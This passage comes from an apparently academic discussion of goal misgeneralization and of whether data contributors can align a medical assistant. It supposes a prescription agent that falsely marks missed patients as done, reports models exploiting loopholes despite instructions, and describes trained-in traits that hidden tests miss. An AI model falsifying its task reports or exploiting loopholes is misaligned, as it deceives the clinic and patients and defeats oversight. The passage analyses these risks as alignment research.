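score on the training levels, if the goal is the coin = score on the training levels, if the goal is the right-hand end

More levels of the same kind can't settle which goal the model learns. That usually depends on which goal is easier for the learning method to pick up. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different algorithm learned to go for the coin after training on the same kind of levels and then practising, without rewards, on levels with the coin elsewhere.

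Varied training data work well as a remedy in this game. The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. This favours contributor control, because a hospital, a publisher and a patient forum together will probably supply more varied cases than any one of them could, and so rule out more of the wrong goals.

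But variety helps only if the data includes cases where different goals would lead to different behavior. Suppose that a doctor reviewed the advice afterwards in all the assistant's training cases. The assistant might learn to give correct advice, or advice that a doctor will approve. These goals can lead to different advice when the doctor is mistaken or when there is no doctor. The hospital's records, the publisher's case studies and the forum's stories could all lack such cases, because until now there has nearly always been a doctor.

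Nobody has a list of all the goals that fit the data, and contributors can supply the missing cases that would rule out a wrong goal only after someone has thought of that goal. This is a bigger difficulty than the number of cases needed. If someone could list 1,000 goals that fit the data, and find cases that each ruled out half of those remaining, ten cases would in principle be enough to identify the right one, although real training would need many examples of each case.

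### A question answerer and an agent

How much this matters depends on what the assistant does. One version only answers questions, using passages that the hospital and the publisher release. Another is an autonomous agent that a clinic tells to keep repeat prescriptions up to date. It spends hours reading records, emailing patients and ordering drugs, with nobody approving each step.

A defender of contributor control can say that the question answerer has little room for goals of its own. This is nearly true if it only displays passages word for word, since it decides only which passages to show and in what order. A version that writes summaries has more room, because it could leave out the warning about kidneys or lean towards a brand, and its honesty comes mostly from its developer's training. But its answers are short, the user can compare them with the passages, and it does nothing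 between questions. A badly learned goal has few opportunities to do harm in a system like this, so the sixth premise may not need to be strictly true.

That reply doesn't hold for the agent. It can look up which drugs suit a patient with kidney disease in the hospital's protocol, but no source contains its plan for the day. If it finds it has missed forty patients, it can tell the clinic or mark them as done, which would be like rewriting the test report to read "passed". Which it does will depend on what its training rewarded.

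Contributors can also refuse permission, which limits both systems whatever their goals are. For example, an agent that can't access the hospital's records can't leak them. Software has to enforce the refusal, since Golechha and colleagues' models used the loopholes after a prompt had told them not to. Refusals are less useful against an agent because it needs wide permissions to do its job. The clinic, for example, can't withhold email addresses from a system whose job is to email patients.

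The most promising reply is that contributors could supply tests as well as data. The hospital could write hundreds of questions in which patients mention their kidneys in passing, and publish how often the assistant's answers take the mention into account. These tests suit the question answerer well because they can closely resemble users' real questions.

Tests can still miss traits that a model has learned from its training data. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With one size of adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%, so a tester who left the instructions out would have seen almost no effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen", the model's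 own name, as their favourite animal, yet still mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions. In OpenAI's experiments, the feature linked to dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although tests of the model's behaviour still showed no misalignment.

An agent is harder to test because the tests must cover long tasks and situations that have never come up, such as a week when no doctor is available to check prescriptions. Contributors may be better than developers at imagining some of these situations. A ward pharmacist, for example, knows what goes wrong over a bank holiday. But if the hospital tests whether the agent admits its mistakes, and the developer retrains it until it does, the hospital and the developer are doing value alignment.
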